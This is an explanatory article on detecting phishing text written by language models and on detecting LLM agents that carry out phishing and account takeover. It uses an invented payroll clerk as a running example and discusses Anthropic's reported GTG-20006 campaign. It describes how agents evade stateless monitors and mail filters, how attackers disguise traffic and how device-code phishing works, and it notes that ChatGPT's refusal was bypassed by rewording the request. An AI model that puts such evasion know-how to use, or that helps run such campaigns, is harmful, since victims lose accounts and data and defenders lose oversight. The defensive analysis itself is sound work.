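# Detecting malicious activity by LLM agents, and how it differs from detecting LLM-written phishing text

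## Messages, agents and the places where each can be detected

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, money or information. The *social engineering* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes definitions ranging from tricking somebody into revealing a password to committing fraud after winning the victim's confidence. Phishing is social engineering through messages that appear to come from a trusted sender. In the typical case, described in the glossary's *phishing* entry, a fraudster poses as a real business or a respectable person to get data such as bank account numbers.

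A fraudster can use a large language model (LLM) in two ways. He can ask it to write a deceptive email and do everything else himself, or he can connect it to software that lets it search the web, send mail and log in to accounts, and have it do the whole job as an agent. A filter can examine the whole email before anybody reads it, but an agent's actions are spread over several companies' computers, and most of them are things honest people do every day.

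### What an agent consists of

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and uses the results to choose the next ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes this process as a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool request, and the tool's output is added to the conversation before the next step. The US agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), similarly describes at least one generative model together with "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Such a system may contain several sub-agents and may run with little or no human oversight.

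Scaffolding is another word for the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. The model itself only requests operations. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models output a structured request (for example, a web search with its search terms), other software performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* applies this to testing, noting that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the two together.

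A trajectory, which some authors call a trace or transcript, is the ordered record of an agent's requests, actions and results over a task. Trajectories can be long. Pramod and colleagues describe a simulated trajectory of 72 messages in which an agent attacks a fictitious company. The agent drafts an email in the IT department's name at message 14 and starts to send it at message 25. It then collects passwords from the replies, logs in to the staff portal, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Between these steps it does harmless, unrelated tasks. A mail filter could examine only the phishing email, which takes up one step.

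### One account, two attacks

Dorota is an invented payroll clerk at an invented haulage firm, and somebody wants the supplier bank details in her mailbox.

Suppose the fraudster uses a model only for the writing. He asks a chatbot for a short notice from an IT department saying that mailboxes are moving to a new server and staff must confirm their passwords by five o'clock. He pastes the text into his own mail program, adds a link to his copy of the real sign-in page, and sends it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of LLM-written phishing, divide such a message into a pretext (the server move and the borrowed identity of the IT department), a requested action (confirm the password), cues that press the reader to comply (the five o'clock deadline) and something that makes the action possible (the link). A filter can examine all of these in the message. The survey leaves out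 registering the web domain, delivering the mail and harvesting the passwords, which the fraudster does by hand in this version of the attack, without the model.

Suppose instead that he gives an agent the goal of getting the firm's supplier bank details. The agent searches the web, finds Dorota's name in a trade newsletter and works out her email address from the pattern of her colleagues' addresses. (MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists the collection of employee names and notes that attackers can derive email addresses from them.) The agent opens a mailbox under a name that sounds like technical support, writes the notice about the server move and sends it to her. Dorota writes back to ask whether the notice also covers the shared payroll mailbox. The agent answers, and she enters her password. The agent then logs in as Dorota (an account takeover), searches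 her mail for "invoice" and "IBAN", opens a few dozen messages and copies the bank details.

The notice could have identical text in both attacks. A filter that judged only the text would then give both the same verdict, even though in one attack a person is waiting for a password and in the other a program is ready to use it within seconds.

### Who holds which records

Each attack leaves records with several organisations. The model provider is the company that runs the model and receives requests to it. The attacked system in this example is the service that handles the firm's mail and sign-ins.

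| Observer | When a model writes only the email | When an agent runs the attack | What its records lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Text, headers and link of one message | The same, plus later messages to Dorota | The research beforehand; the use of the password |
| Model provider | One request and one reply | Requests, tool calls and the results that the harness returns | Independent proof of what happened outside; work done with other models |
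| Attacked system | Nothing until somebody uses the password | Logins, searches, opened messages, commands | The attacker's instructions; the model's messages and tool calls |
| Owner of the firm's network | A connection to the copied sign-in page | The same, and more if the agent runs on a machine inside the network | Most of the content, which encryption hides |

The headers in the first row are the lines of an email that record its sender, its route and the results of checks on the sending domain. They can expose a forged sender whether a person or an LLM wrote the text.

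The provider sees the most of what an agent does, but how much it sees depends on where the tools run. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes server tools, such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure, from client tools, such as a command line, which run in the customer's application. If Dorota's attacker uses a client tool to log in, the login reaches her firm from his machine or a server he has rented, with no sign that the provider was involved. The provider has the tool call requesting the login and whatever text the harness sends back as the result. If an attacker runs a freely downloadable model on his own hardware, there is no outside provider, and the provider's row of the table is empty.

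Defenders of an attacked system rely on telemetry, the records that activity leaves on the system, such as logins, commands and network requests. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Say Shibboleth* that these defenders can see the network requests that reach the target and any commands the attacker manages to run there, but not the agent's messages or internal tool calls.

Mailbox telemetry can be quite detailed. Microsoft logs separate events for messages sent, messages read or accessed, and searches in a mailbox. The access records include the network address and client software used to open the mail, along with a session identifier that, according to Microsoft, helps investigators separate an intruder's actions from the owner's. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detect Remote Email Collection via Abnormal Login and Programmatic Access* (2025) describes how to combine such records. The defender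 looks for an unusual sign-in followed, within a chosen period, by scripted access to the mailbox, and sets limits for how many messages one session may open, how often it may search for keywords and how far the login may be from the user's usual places. One clue is the user agent, a short text that client software sends to identify itself to a server. A user agent that names a scripting library suggests automation, but not a language model in particular, since a short script that uses no model could leave the same entry.

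These records exist only where somebody has switched them on and kept them. In June 2023 the US State Department discovered hackers backed by the Chinese state in its officials' mailboxes. It could do so because it had paid for a licence with extra logging, according to the *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Microsoft afterwards gave more of its customers the same logs and switched on all but two of them automatically. The exceptions, according to Microsoft, are searches in mailboxes and searches in SharePoint, its document store. In Dorota's case the search for "IBAN" is the action that most plainly shows what the intruder wants, and a firm that never changed the setting would have no record of it. Microsoft also warns that an intruder can download a mailbox to a desktop mail program, disconnect and read everything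 offline. The log then contains the download but none of the reading, so Microsoft advises investigators to treat the whole mailbox as compromised.

The agent's opening research is even harder to detect. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020) states that much of this activity may happen out of the target's view and is common enough to cause many false alarms. It suggests that defenders focus on later stages, such as entry. No single observer sees the whole attack. The provider may have the instruction to steal bank details but be unable to confirm that any theft took place, while Dorota's employer may find forty opened messages without knowing what prompted them. Combining the two sets of records requires cooperation between companies that may not know of each other's involvement.

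### Three questions that detectors answer

Detectors also differ in purpose. Some estimate whether a machine produced a text or an action, some assess whether it is harmful, and others are meant to identify who or what is behind it. These questions are easy to confuse, but an answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

Dorota's real IT department may move its mailboxes next month and may well use an LLM to write the announcement. A perfect detector of machine-written text, if one existed, would flag that announcement and pass a fraudulent server-move notice that the attacker had typed himself. Used as a phishing filter, it would misclassify both messages, even though it had correctly identified which one an LLM wrote.

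The same thing happens with actions. Dorota could authorise an assistant agent to sort her invoices. It would sign in from a data centre, search for "invoice" and open forty messages in a minute, and the mailbox log would look much as it does after the theft. Both sessions are automated, but she permitted only one of them, and the log entry for a search doesn't record permission. The problem is harder when the firm hires a security tester to attack it, because the tester's agent may also send the deceptive email and use the captured password.

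Pasquini and colleagues point out that investigators have traditionally tried to establish *who* carried out an intrusion, and that with agents there is also the question of *what* carried it out, meaning the model and the harness. Inferring the model or the harness from the traces its activity leaves is called fingerprinting. A successful fingerprint would let Dorota's firm compare the break-in with attacks on other firms and test its defences against the same software. It would not identify the man who gave the instructions, since many people, including the hired tester, can run the same model in the same harness. A provider can get closer to identifying a person through the account that paid for the requests, if the account details are genuine.

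### Monitors and their errors

A stateless monitor is a detector that judges only the current message or request. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier interactions and judges them together. In Pramod and colleagues' formulation, if a trajectory so far consists of the messages m₁, m₂, … , mₜ, a stateless monitor reads only mₜ, while a cumulative monitor reads the entire sequence for each judgement. A stateful monitor can also work from less than the full sequence, for instance from a running score or its own earlier findings.

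A stateless monitor at the model provider has little basis for flagging the tool call "log in to this mailbox with this password", because ordinary office software makes such requests all day. A stateful monitor also has a record of the earlier step, in which the agent posed as technical support to get the password from the mailbox's owner. This advantage depends on linkage, the ability to tell that separate requests, sessions or accounts belong to the same actor. If the attacker uses one account to write the technical support message and another to log in, a monitor that cannot connect the accounts has only two short records, one of the message and one of the login.

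Two quantities determine how useful a detector's flags are. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. The base rate is the share of all observed cases that are malicious.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on the base rate, the proportion of sessions that are malicious. Suppose a provider handles a million agent sessions in a week and 100 of them are malicious, a base rate of 0.01%. Its detector catches 90 of the 100 and has a false positive rate of 1%. It therefore also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, so only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, fewer than one in a hundred. On a test set in which half the sessions were malicious, about 99 in 100 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

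Because benchmarks necessarily contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic, Pramod and colleagues use a measure that doesn't depend on that share. They cap the false positive rate and measure how many attacks the monitor catches within that limit. In deployment, the number of flags human reviewers have time to read determines the limit. At the hypothetical provider, reviewers would open about 111 harmless sessions for every malicious one.

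## How detectors of LLM-written phishing text work

To judge the text of Dorota's server-move notice, a filter extracts it from the email, cleans it and computes features, which are numbers that describe the text. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell phishing from legitimate mail, combines the features into a score. The filter flags the email if the score reaches a threshold. Some newer detectors skip the features and ask an LLM whether the email is phishing.

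### From an email to a score

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that classifies emails by their features. The detector first puts the text in lower case, removes numbers, punctuation and very common words, and replaces each web address with the word "link". It then corrects spelling and splits words that have run together, to counter phishers who sometimes misspell or join words so that a filter won't recognise them. In a fake payment notice that used the name of the travel company Expedia, it changed "settlment" to "settlement" and "apayment" to "a payment".

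Cleaning an email can also remove evidence. If every web address is replaced with the word "link", the classifier can't distinguish a firm's real sign-in page from a fraudster's copy. For this reason, Lee (2025), in *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models*, kept the addresses behind links and images. Lee also found emails containing random text in font size zero, which people can't see but filters still process.

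The simplest features come from counting words. A measure called TF-IDF gives a word a high value if it is frequent in this email and rare in the whole collection:

TF-IDF = log(1 + times the word occurs in the email) × log(number of emails ÷ number of emails containing the word)

Suppose the collection has 1,000 emails and the notice contains "password" and "please" twice each. If "password" occurs in 10 of the emails, its value is log 3 × log 100, or about 5.1. If "please" occurs in 800, its value is about 0.2. Kulal and colleagues kept the 100 most significant terms, including phrases of two or three words.

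TF-IDF treats "password" and "passcode" as unrelated. Embeddings avoid this by giving each word a list of numbers, learned from the words that occur near it, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Kulal and colleagues tried two embedding methods, Word2Vec and GloVe, each with 100 numbers per word. They represented each email by the average of its words' lists, which discards word order.

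The classifier then weighs the features. Logistic regression, the simplest that Kulal and colleagues tested, multiplies each feature x by a learned weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If z is 1.5, the score is about 0.82. The filter flags the email at the usual threshold of 0.5 but not at a threshold of 0.9. With a higher threshold, the filter flags fewer legitimate emails but misses more phishing.

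### Results on old, new and LLM-written mail

Kulal and colleagues paired each of three kinds of features with each of five kinds of classifier. They trained and first tested the 15 combinations on 29,500 phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and 120,000 legitimate emails that employees of the energy company Enron wrote between 1997 and 2001. A second test, meant to resemble deployment, used 4,491 phishing emails from 2015 to 2024 and 22,458 Enron emails from 2001 and 2002.

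They measured precision (the share of flags that are correct), recall (the share of phishing emails that the detector flags) and F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A small neural network with Word2Vec features had the best F1 in both tests:

| Measure for the best combination | Basic cleaning | With spelling correction and word splitting |
|---|---|---|
| F1, first test | 99.19% | 99.49% |
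| F1, second test | 86.64% | 84.39% |
| Precision, second test | 83.44% | 77.16% |
| Recall, second test | 90.09% | 93.12% |

Kulal and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the extra cleaning consistently improved detection. In the second test, it raised F1 in nine combinations and lowered it in six, including the best one. The percentages in the table imply that, with the extra cleaning, the best combination caught about 136 more phishing emails but wrongly flagged about 435 more legitimate ones. Its false positive rate rose from 3.6% to 5.5%.

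F1 fell from about 99% on the first test to about 85% on the second, a much larger change than any effect of cleaning on this combination. Even the second test may be too easy, because all the legitimate emails came from one company around 2001 and the phishing was at least 13 years newer. A classifier could separate many of them by topic and period without learning anything about deception.

To test the detectors on LLM-written phishing, the team asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 to impersonate trusted American brands. Both models' safety training interfered, and many of the roughly 300 emails were unconvincing. The team kept 88, 43 from GPT-4o and 45 from Llama 3. Each detector caught between 41 and all 88 of them. The extra cleaning again helped nine combinations and hurt six, and in one case it cut the number caught from 82 to 41. The benefit may have been uneven because LLM-written text has few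 misspellings to repair.

All 88 emails were phishing, so this test can't measure false positives. A program that flagged every email would also have scored 100%.

The extra cleaning helped more against deliberate misspelling. Kulal and colleagues used programs that change letters, for example "account" to "acc0unt", until the classifier accepts a phishing email as legitimate. One program produced 318 emails that fooled the neural network trained with basic cleaning, and the network recognised only 58 of them after cleaning. The same program produced 412 emails that fooled the network trained with the extra cleaning, which recognised 366 of them after cleaning. The program chose its misspellings before the cleaning ran, so an attacker who could test each variant against the whole pipeline might do better.

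### Writing style and persuasion

Stylometry measures writing style with statistics such as sentence length, punctuation and the number of errors. According to research surveyed by Chen and colleagues, LLM-written phishing has less punctuation, fewer spelling mistakes, fewer numbers, and more verbs and pronouns than human-written phishing. A classifier can use these counts as features, just as it can use word counts.

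*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, a study from Teesside University, tested detection by writing style on 63 phishing emails generated by GPT-4o. The best classifier, XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, reached 96% accuracy. Sentence complexity and signs of urgency were among the most useful features. The study lists its small sample and use of a single LLM as limitations.

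Such accuracy often doesn't carry over to other emails. Chen and colleagues ran ten published detectors, without retraining them, on public collections of human-written and LLM-written emails. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a detector that is always right and about 0 for one that does no better than chance. A stylometric detector that uses XGBoost scored between 0.005 and 0.23 on eight sets of LLM-written emails. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written emails, scored 0.78 on those and 0.53 on LLM-written ones.

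*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a 98.96% success rate for a detector that uses the language model T5 to identify LLM-written phishing. A detector that appears to be the same one scored from −0.15 to 0.41 in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, depending on which of six LLMs had written the emails.

Nine of the ten detectors did worse on the LLM-written mail. Chen and colleagues caution that the collections also differ in other ways, so LLM authorship may not be the whole cause. They found one plausible mechanism by scoring each email for pairs of persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority combined with a claim that time or supply is short. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every pair. In LLM-written mail, phishing scored higher on only two of the 21 pairs, and legitimate mail scored higher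 on twelve. An LLM adds friendliness and appeals to authority to legitimate mail too, sometimes more than it adds to phishing.

Some cues help detect phishing emails whether a person or an LLM wrote them. One detector in Chen and colleagues' survey has an LLM look for signs of social engineering in an email and passes the answers to a simple classifier. Its training set contained only traditional phishing and legitimate mail. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* reports that the detector achieved an F1 of 91% on 333 LLM-written spear-phishing emails (phishing tailored to one recipient).

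### LLMs as judges

An LLM can also classify the email directly. Lee prompts the model to act as a cybersecurity expert and analyse the subject line, body, sender and links. The model must return a fixed set of fields: whether the email is phishing, a risk level, any social engineering elements, recommended actions and a brief reason. A person can check the reason, which is an advantage over a bare score. Llama 3.1's output for a fake Facebook security alert included the mismatch between the sender's address and the name "Facebook".

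Lee tested four models on 6,867 emails, of which 4,904 were phishing. The best, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached 97.21% accuracy and wrongly flagged 93 of 1,962 legitimate emails, or 4.7%. At that rate, an office that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 470 false alarms.

Mistral Large missed only five phishing emails but flagged 1,337 legitimate ones. Lee reports its accuracy as 87.95%, but the published counts give 80%. Since 71% of the emails were phishing, a program that flagged every email would have been 71% accurate.

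*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports a better result, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly with no false positives. The sample is too small to show that false positives would be negligible in daily use. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.8%. All five judges date from 2024, and current models may well do better.

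Lee's models tended to miss phishing that addressed the recipient by name, mentioned their job and employer, and had a plausible purpose. This is a serious gap because LLMs have made such personal detail easy to add. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which software searched the web for each person's email address and had an LLM write an email based on the results. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. It made no difference whether a human or an LLM had written the generic emails, so the gain came from the personal information and not from machine authorship.

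Lee's models wrongly let shortened links pass because they recognised the well-known shortening service, and they flagged some legitimate emails because the senders' domains were unusual. Lee suggests sending the addresses to a separate security service and giving its report to the LLM.

### Marks in a model's output

The owner of a model can have it mark what it writes, which makes the text easier to recognise. Chen and colleagues describe a method by Pang and colleagues (2025) that links phishing triggers in a request to hidden tags in the reply. Software that finds a tag can block the text before it reaches anybody. The tag also carries information about what the user asked for, whereas a general watermark, which a model would put into all its output, could show only that the model wrote the text.

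A watermark helps only if the fraudster uses a model that adds one. He can download a model that doesn't, and he may be able to remove a watermark by having another model reword the text. The recipient's mail filter would also need to know how to detect the watermark. Perhaps for these reasons, most work has focused on examining finished text. Of the 18 defences that Chen and colleagues list, 15 examine the finished text and only three examine the request to the model.

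### How much malicious email LLMs write

Nobody can say for certain whether a human or an LLM wrote a particular email found in the wild. To measure false positives, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, therefore used emails sent before ChatGPT became public in November 2022, which humans almost certainly wrote. The share of these emails that a detector flags as LLM-written is its false positive rate.

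The researchers applied three such detectors to hundreds of thousands of malicious and unwanted emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. Using the most precise of the three, they estimated that LLMs wrote at least 51% of the spam in April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment, the figure was 14%.

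According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the LLM-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but did not differ significantly in urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests attackers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted clicks. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their emails and had not changed their strategies.

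These estimates cover only emails that Barracuda's products detected. If LLM-written emails get through more often, the true share is higher. The data also end in April 2025, and the share had been rising since ChatGPT's release. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed "signs of AI use", but that criterion is looser, so the figures aren't comparable.

### Author and purpose

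Even an exact figure for malicious mail wouldn't tell a filter what to do with an email that an LLM wrote, because author and purpose can combine in four ways:

| | Honest purpose | Deceptive purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Human author** | Dorota's IT department types a notice about a real server move | The fraudster types a notice about an invented one |
| **LLM author** | The IT department has a chatbot write its notice | The fraudster has a chatbot write his |

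A phishing filter has to separate phishing from legitimate email, which a detector of machine-written text doesn't do, because it only identifies whether an LLM wrote the message. If the filter flags every LLM-written email, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how many honest people use LLMs to write email.

Suppose a mailbox receives 1,000 emails, 100 of them spam, and that LLMs wrote 51 of the spam emails, in line with Hao and colleagues' estimate, and 30% of the 900 legitimate ones (an invented figure). A perfect detector of LLM authorship would flag 51 spam emails and 270 legitimate ones. About 16% of the flagged emails would be spam, compared with 10% of all the emails. If legitimate senders used LLMs as much as spammers do, that share would fall to 10%, and the flag would not help identify spam.

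Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) suggests that machine authorship may still be a valuable indicator for a phishing filter. The example partly supports this, since 16% is more than 10%. But the indicator gets weaker as more offices adopt writing assistants.

Separating the columns is harder, because the text may be the same in both. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports that ChatGPT refused to write a phishing email but complied when asked for an "informative email" instead. The paper concludes that a good phishing email differs from a marketing email only in its intention.

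*Enhancing email spam detection with LLMs* (2025), a talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, describes the same difficulty for word-based filters. A fake PayPal email and a real one contain nearly the same words. The speaker's filter therefore also uses information outside the text, such as the number of attachments and the order of the headers.

Researchers can test whether a detector has learned to recognise phishing or just LLM-written text. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) presents a collection of emails labelled separately by type (phishing, spam or legitimate) and author (human or LLM), so testers can calculate the error rate for each combination. A detector that flags many legitimate LLM-written emails and passes human-written phishing has learned to recognise LLM-written text rather than phishing.

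### Where text detection stops

Most steps of the attack on Dorota's firm produce no sentences for a text detector to analyze. A login record, for instance, contains none. Kulal and colleagues' Word2Vec pipeline represents an input without any known words as a row of zeros. The logistic regression formula then multiplies every weight by zero, leaving only the constant b, so Dorota's own login and the fraudster's would get the same score.

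The only text in the search is the word "IBAN", which payroll clerks also search for. An LLM judge reading the entry would find no false identity, deadline or request. Like any stateless monitor, it would miss the earlier steps that make the search suspicious.

The email still matters a great deal in an attack that starts with one, because if the filter stops the server-move notice, Dorota never enters her password and the later steps cannot follow. Such attacks are common and effective. According to Lee, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 116,473 phishing campaigns in the first quarter of 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* reports an experiment with 101 participants in which 54% clicked on a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written without human help. Emails by human experts did equally well, and control emails had a 12%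 click rate.

A text filter can act before any of those clicks, and it can use evidence about the sender as well as the wording. But if the fraudster already has Dorota's password, for instance from a breach of another site where she used it, he doesn't need to write to her.

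## When an agent runs the phishing campaign itself

The agent that attacked Dorota's firm is fictional, but real attackers have automated most of the same steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on misuse of its Claude models, describes a group that used AI to prepare phishing campaigns, send the emails and watch for victims. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 (GTG stands for "generative threat group") and considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage.

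### The GTG-20006 campaigns

The group used AI to collect public information and build lists of targets. AI-driven workflows then researched and registered web domains and set up the hosting for the phishing emails. Other workflows sent the emails and monitored the attackers' control channels for signs that a victim had fallen for one. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the stored instructions, called skills, that drove the workflows.

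Once the group had access to an organisation's accounts, it used AI to register its own devices there, which helped it keep that access. It also used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, some of it from bulk mailbox exports. Anthropic had described a similar way of working in November 2025, in an intrusion it labelled GTG-1002, and now finds it among every class of attacker it investigates.

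Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The total includes targets of planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks, so it is not a count of victims. The group's platform for stealing cloud email took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

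Almost all of this comes from Anthropic's own investigation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports the findings without independently confirming them. Microsoft's July account of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi gives some outside support for one part of the operation, which used the same technique. Anthropic also cautions that it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they can't show how common such campaigns are.

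### Device-code phishing

GTG-20006 got into accounts mainly through device-code phishing, which abuses a real sign-in method for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions and printers. The television displays a short code instead of a password prompt. The owner enters the code in a browser on another device and signs in there, and the account service then gives the television access.

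In the attack, the fraudster's software takes the television's place. It requests a code from Microsoft, and the fraudster gives Dorota the code under a pretext, such as an invoice she must sign in to read. She opens Microsoft's genuine device sign-in page and enters the code, along with her password and second factor if the page asks for them. Microsoft then issues the fraudster's software an access token, which lets it into her account. He never learns her password, and her second factor doesn't stop him because she has supplied it herself.

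The technique is older than the September report. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes attackers who sent fake Teams meeting invitations and had the recipients sign in with a code the attackers had generated. Codes expire after 15 minutes, so a code sent by email fails if the recipient opens the message too late. In April 2026 Microsoft described a separate, larger campaign that solved this problem by generating the code only when the victim clicked on the phishing page. The page often copied the code to the victim's clipboard, and it checked every three to five seconds whether the victim had finished signing in. The attackers also used generative AI to tailor emails to each recipient's job.

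In device-code phishing, Dorota enters her password on Microsoft's real sign-in page, so a filter can't detect the attack by comparing that page's address with the real one. An advisory from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm regulator, lists this use of Microsoft's portal as a way of appearing trustworthy. The email still has to lead her there, and in the April campaign its links passed through hijacked legitimate sites and cloud services that many honest businesses use. Blocking those services outright would also block the businesses' mail.

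The email also needs a pretext, which a text filter can check. One lure in the April campaign was a notice headed "Action Required: Password Expiration", which has the pressure that text detectors look for. Microsoft still uses message content for detection, along with the sender's behaviour and signs of a wider campaign. But a plausible meeting invitation may contain no such pressure, and the message doesn't include the decisive fact that somebody else's software requested the code.

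### Signals outside the text

Each stage of such a campaign leaves other evidence. Defenders already use most of it, though the GTG-20006 report doesn't say which signals, if any, alerted the targets to the group.

| Stage | Signal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the campaign | A new domain, or one that imitates a known service | Reputation checks are established practice; their value against GTG-20006 is an inference |
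| Sending | A sender the organisation rarely hears from; similar emails to many organisations at once | Established practice |
| Signing in | A device-code sign-in soon after a click in an email | Established practice |
| Keeping access | A newly registered device; new rules that hide or forward mail | Established practice |
| Stealing mail | Bulk export; access through an unusual internet provider | Established practice, though attackers can disguise the software they use |
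| The whole sequence | One automated system behind every stage | An inference from the case |

A newly registered domain has no history of honest use, which is a reason to distrust it. The attackers in the April campaign avoided this problem by using hijacked sites that already had good reputations. They also used random subdomains, so that blocking one address would not necessarily stop the rest. GTG-20006 could probably replace a blocked domain with little effort, since its workflows already handled registration. However, Anthropic documents that kind of replacement only for the group's malware, which agents modified and rebuilt whenever a security product detected it.

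Sending patterns are most useful to a company that handles mail for many organisations. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated business email compromise campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, or about 1.6 users per organisation. Dorota's firm would have seen one or two emails, too few to show a pattern, while Microsoft could see more than 370 arriving every minute on average. A group that picks its targets as carefully as GTG-20006 would produce a much smaller burst, or none.

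Sign-in records connect the email to what happened next, and Microsoft provides two ways to check them that don't depend on the email's wording. One is an alert for a device-code sign-in that follows a click in an email from a rare sender. The other is a published search for risky sign-ins by users who clicked a suspicious link, covering the period from two minutes before the click to seven minutes after it.

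Other published searches cover what intruders do with the account. Some of the April attackers registered a new device within ten minutes of getting in, which gave them a longer-lasting token. Others waited several hours before creating mail rules or copying messages, to avoid immediate detection. One search looks for mail rules whose names contain only punctuation marks, and another looks for mailbox access through an internet provider the user doesn't normally use. Microsoft gives no false positive rates for these searches.

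Software that imitates a real mail client can weaken the mailbox signal. Anthropic describes an Iranian actor, GTG-30006, who had Claude design scripts for downloading mailboxes in bulk. The scripts sent the real Outlook program's user agent and used Microsoft's own application identifiers, and Anthropic considers their traffic indistinguishable from Outlook's. The actor used Claude to build and test the scripts, not to run live thefts. Defenders can't rely on the client program's name to detect software like this. An unusual volume of downloads might still stand out, unless the thief downloads slowly.

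These signals can reveal a phishing campaign or a stolen account, but they don't show that an LLM agent was responsible, and neither do the mailbox records in Dorota's case. Microsoft links the April campaign to EvilTokens, a phishing kit that criminals can rent. Because GTG-20006 used Anthropic's models, the company could see that AI workflows connected the stages of the group's campaigns.

### Reading the whole conversation

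A phishing agent can also reply to its victims. When Dorota asked whether the server notice covered the payroll mailbox, the agent's answer persuaded her. A single-email classifier would have classified that answer alone, which might have been one harmless sentence. A conversation-level detector is a stateful monitor of text, so it can detect, for example, that a recruiter who began by complimenting Dorota's career is now asking for her bank details.

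In *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs*, an early paper on LLMs in such conversations, Ai and colleagues (2024) built SEConvo, a collection of LLM-generated social engineering conversations, and a detection system called ConvoSentinel. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) updated ConvoSentinel with newer models and tested it on 1,350 conversations of their own. In each conversation, one LLM played a recruiter, journalist or funding agency and another played a person with a given personality. The first LLM had instructions to extract personal data, financial details or intellectual property in 900 conversations, and played the same roles without that goal in the other 450.

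| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given no examples | 57.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o, given one malicious and one harmless example | 66.8% | 51.7% |
| ConvoSentinel with GPT-4o | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| SE-OmniGuard | 81.3% | 81.5% |

The paper's text sometimes names the smaller GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o. In SE-OmniGuard, Kumarage and colleagues' own system, a larger model directs several smaller ones, which separately examine the attacker's tactics, the information the victim gives away and whether the attacker is exploiting the victim's personality. The system has to know the victim's personality in advance, which a real messaging service usually wouldn't.

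The published scores are consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of malicious and harmless conversations. If the test set was split that way, GPT-4o with no examples in its prompt caught only about 16% of the malicious conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. SE-OmniGuard caught about 82% but flagged about 19% of the harmless ones. On a service where 10 in every 1,000 conversations were malicious, SE-OmniGuard would catch about eight of them and raise about 190 false alarms.

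Kumarage and colleagues found that failed attacks were comparatively easy to detect because the attacker kept openly asking for information. It was harder to detect attacks in which the attacker had gained the victim's trust but not yet obtained the information. Existing detectors relied too heavily on the exchange of sensitive information, so they may detect an attack only after the victim has handed that information over.

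Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, therefore measured when a model intervenes as well as whether it does. They wrote 300 conversations between a renter and somebody offering a home, 240 of them scams. The model under test read each conversation a step at a time, at up to five points, and chose whether to continue, verify, warn or stop. An intervention counted as early only if it came before the message that asked for the money, documents or other dangerous action:

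early intervention = 1 if t(first intervention) < t(dangerous request), otherwise 0

The model also had to identify what was wrong. The contact might lack the authority they claimed, be a real agent with no control over that flat, or offer too little proof. In the remaining scams, the contact, flat and application were genuine, but the payment or documents would go through an unauthorised channel. Device-code phishing is similar because the sign-in page is genuine but the access goes to the wrong party.

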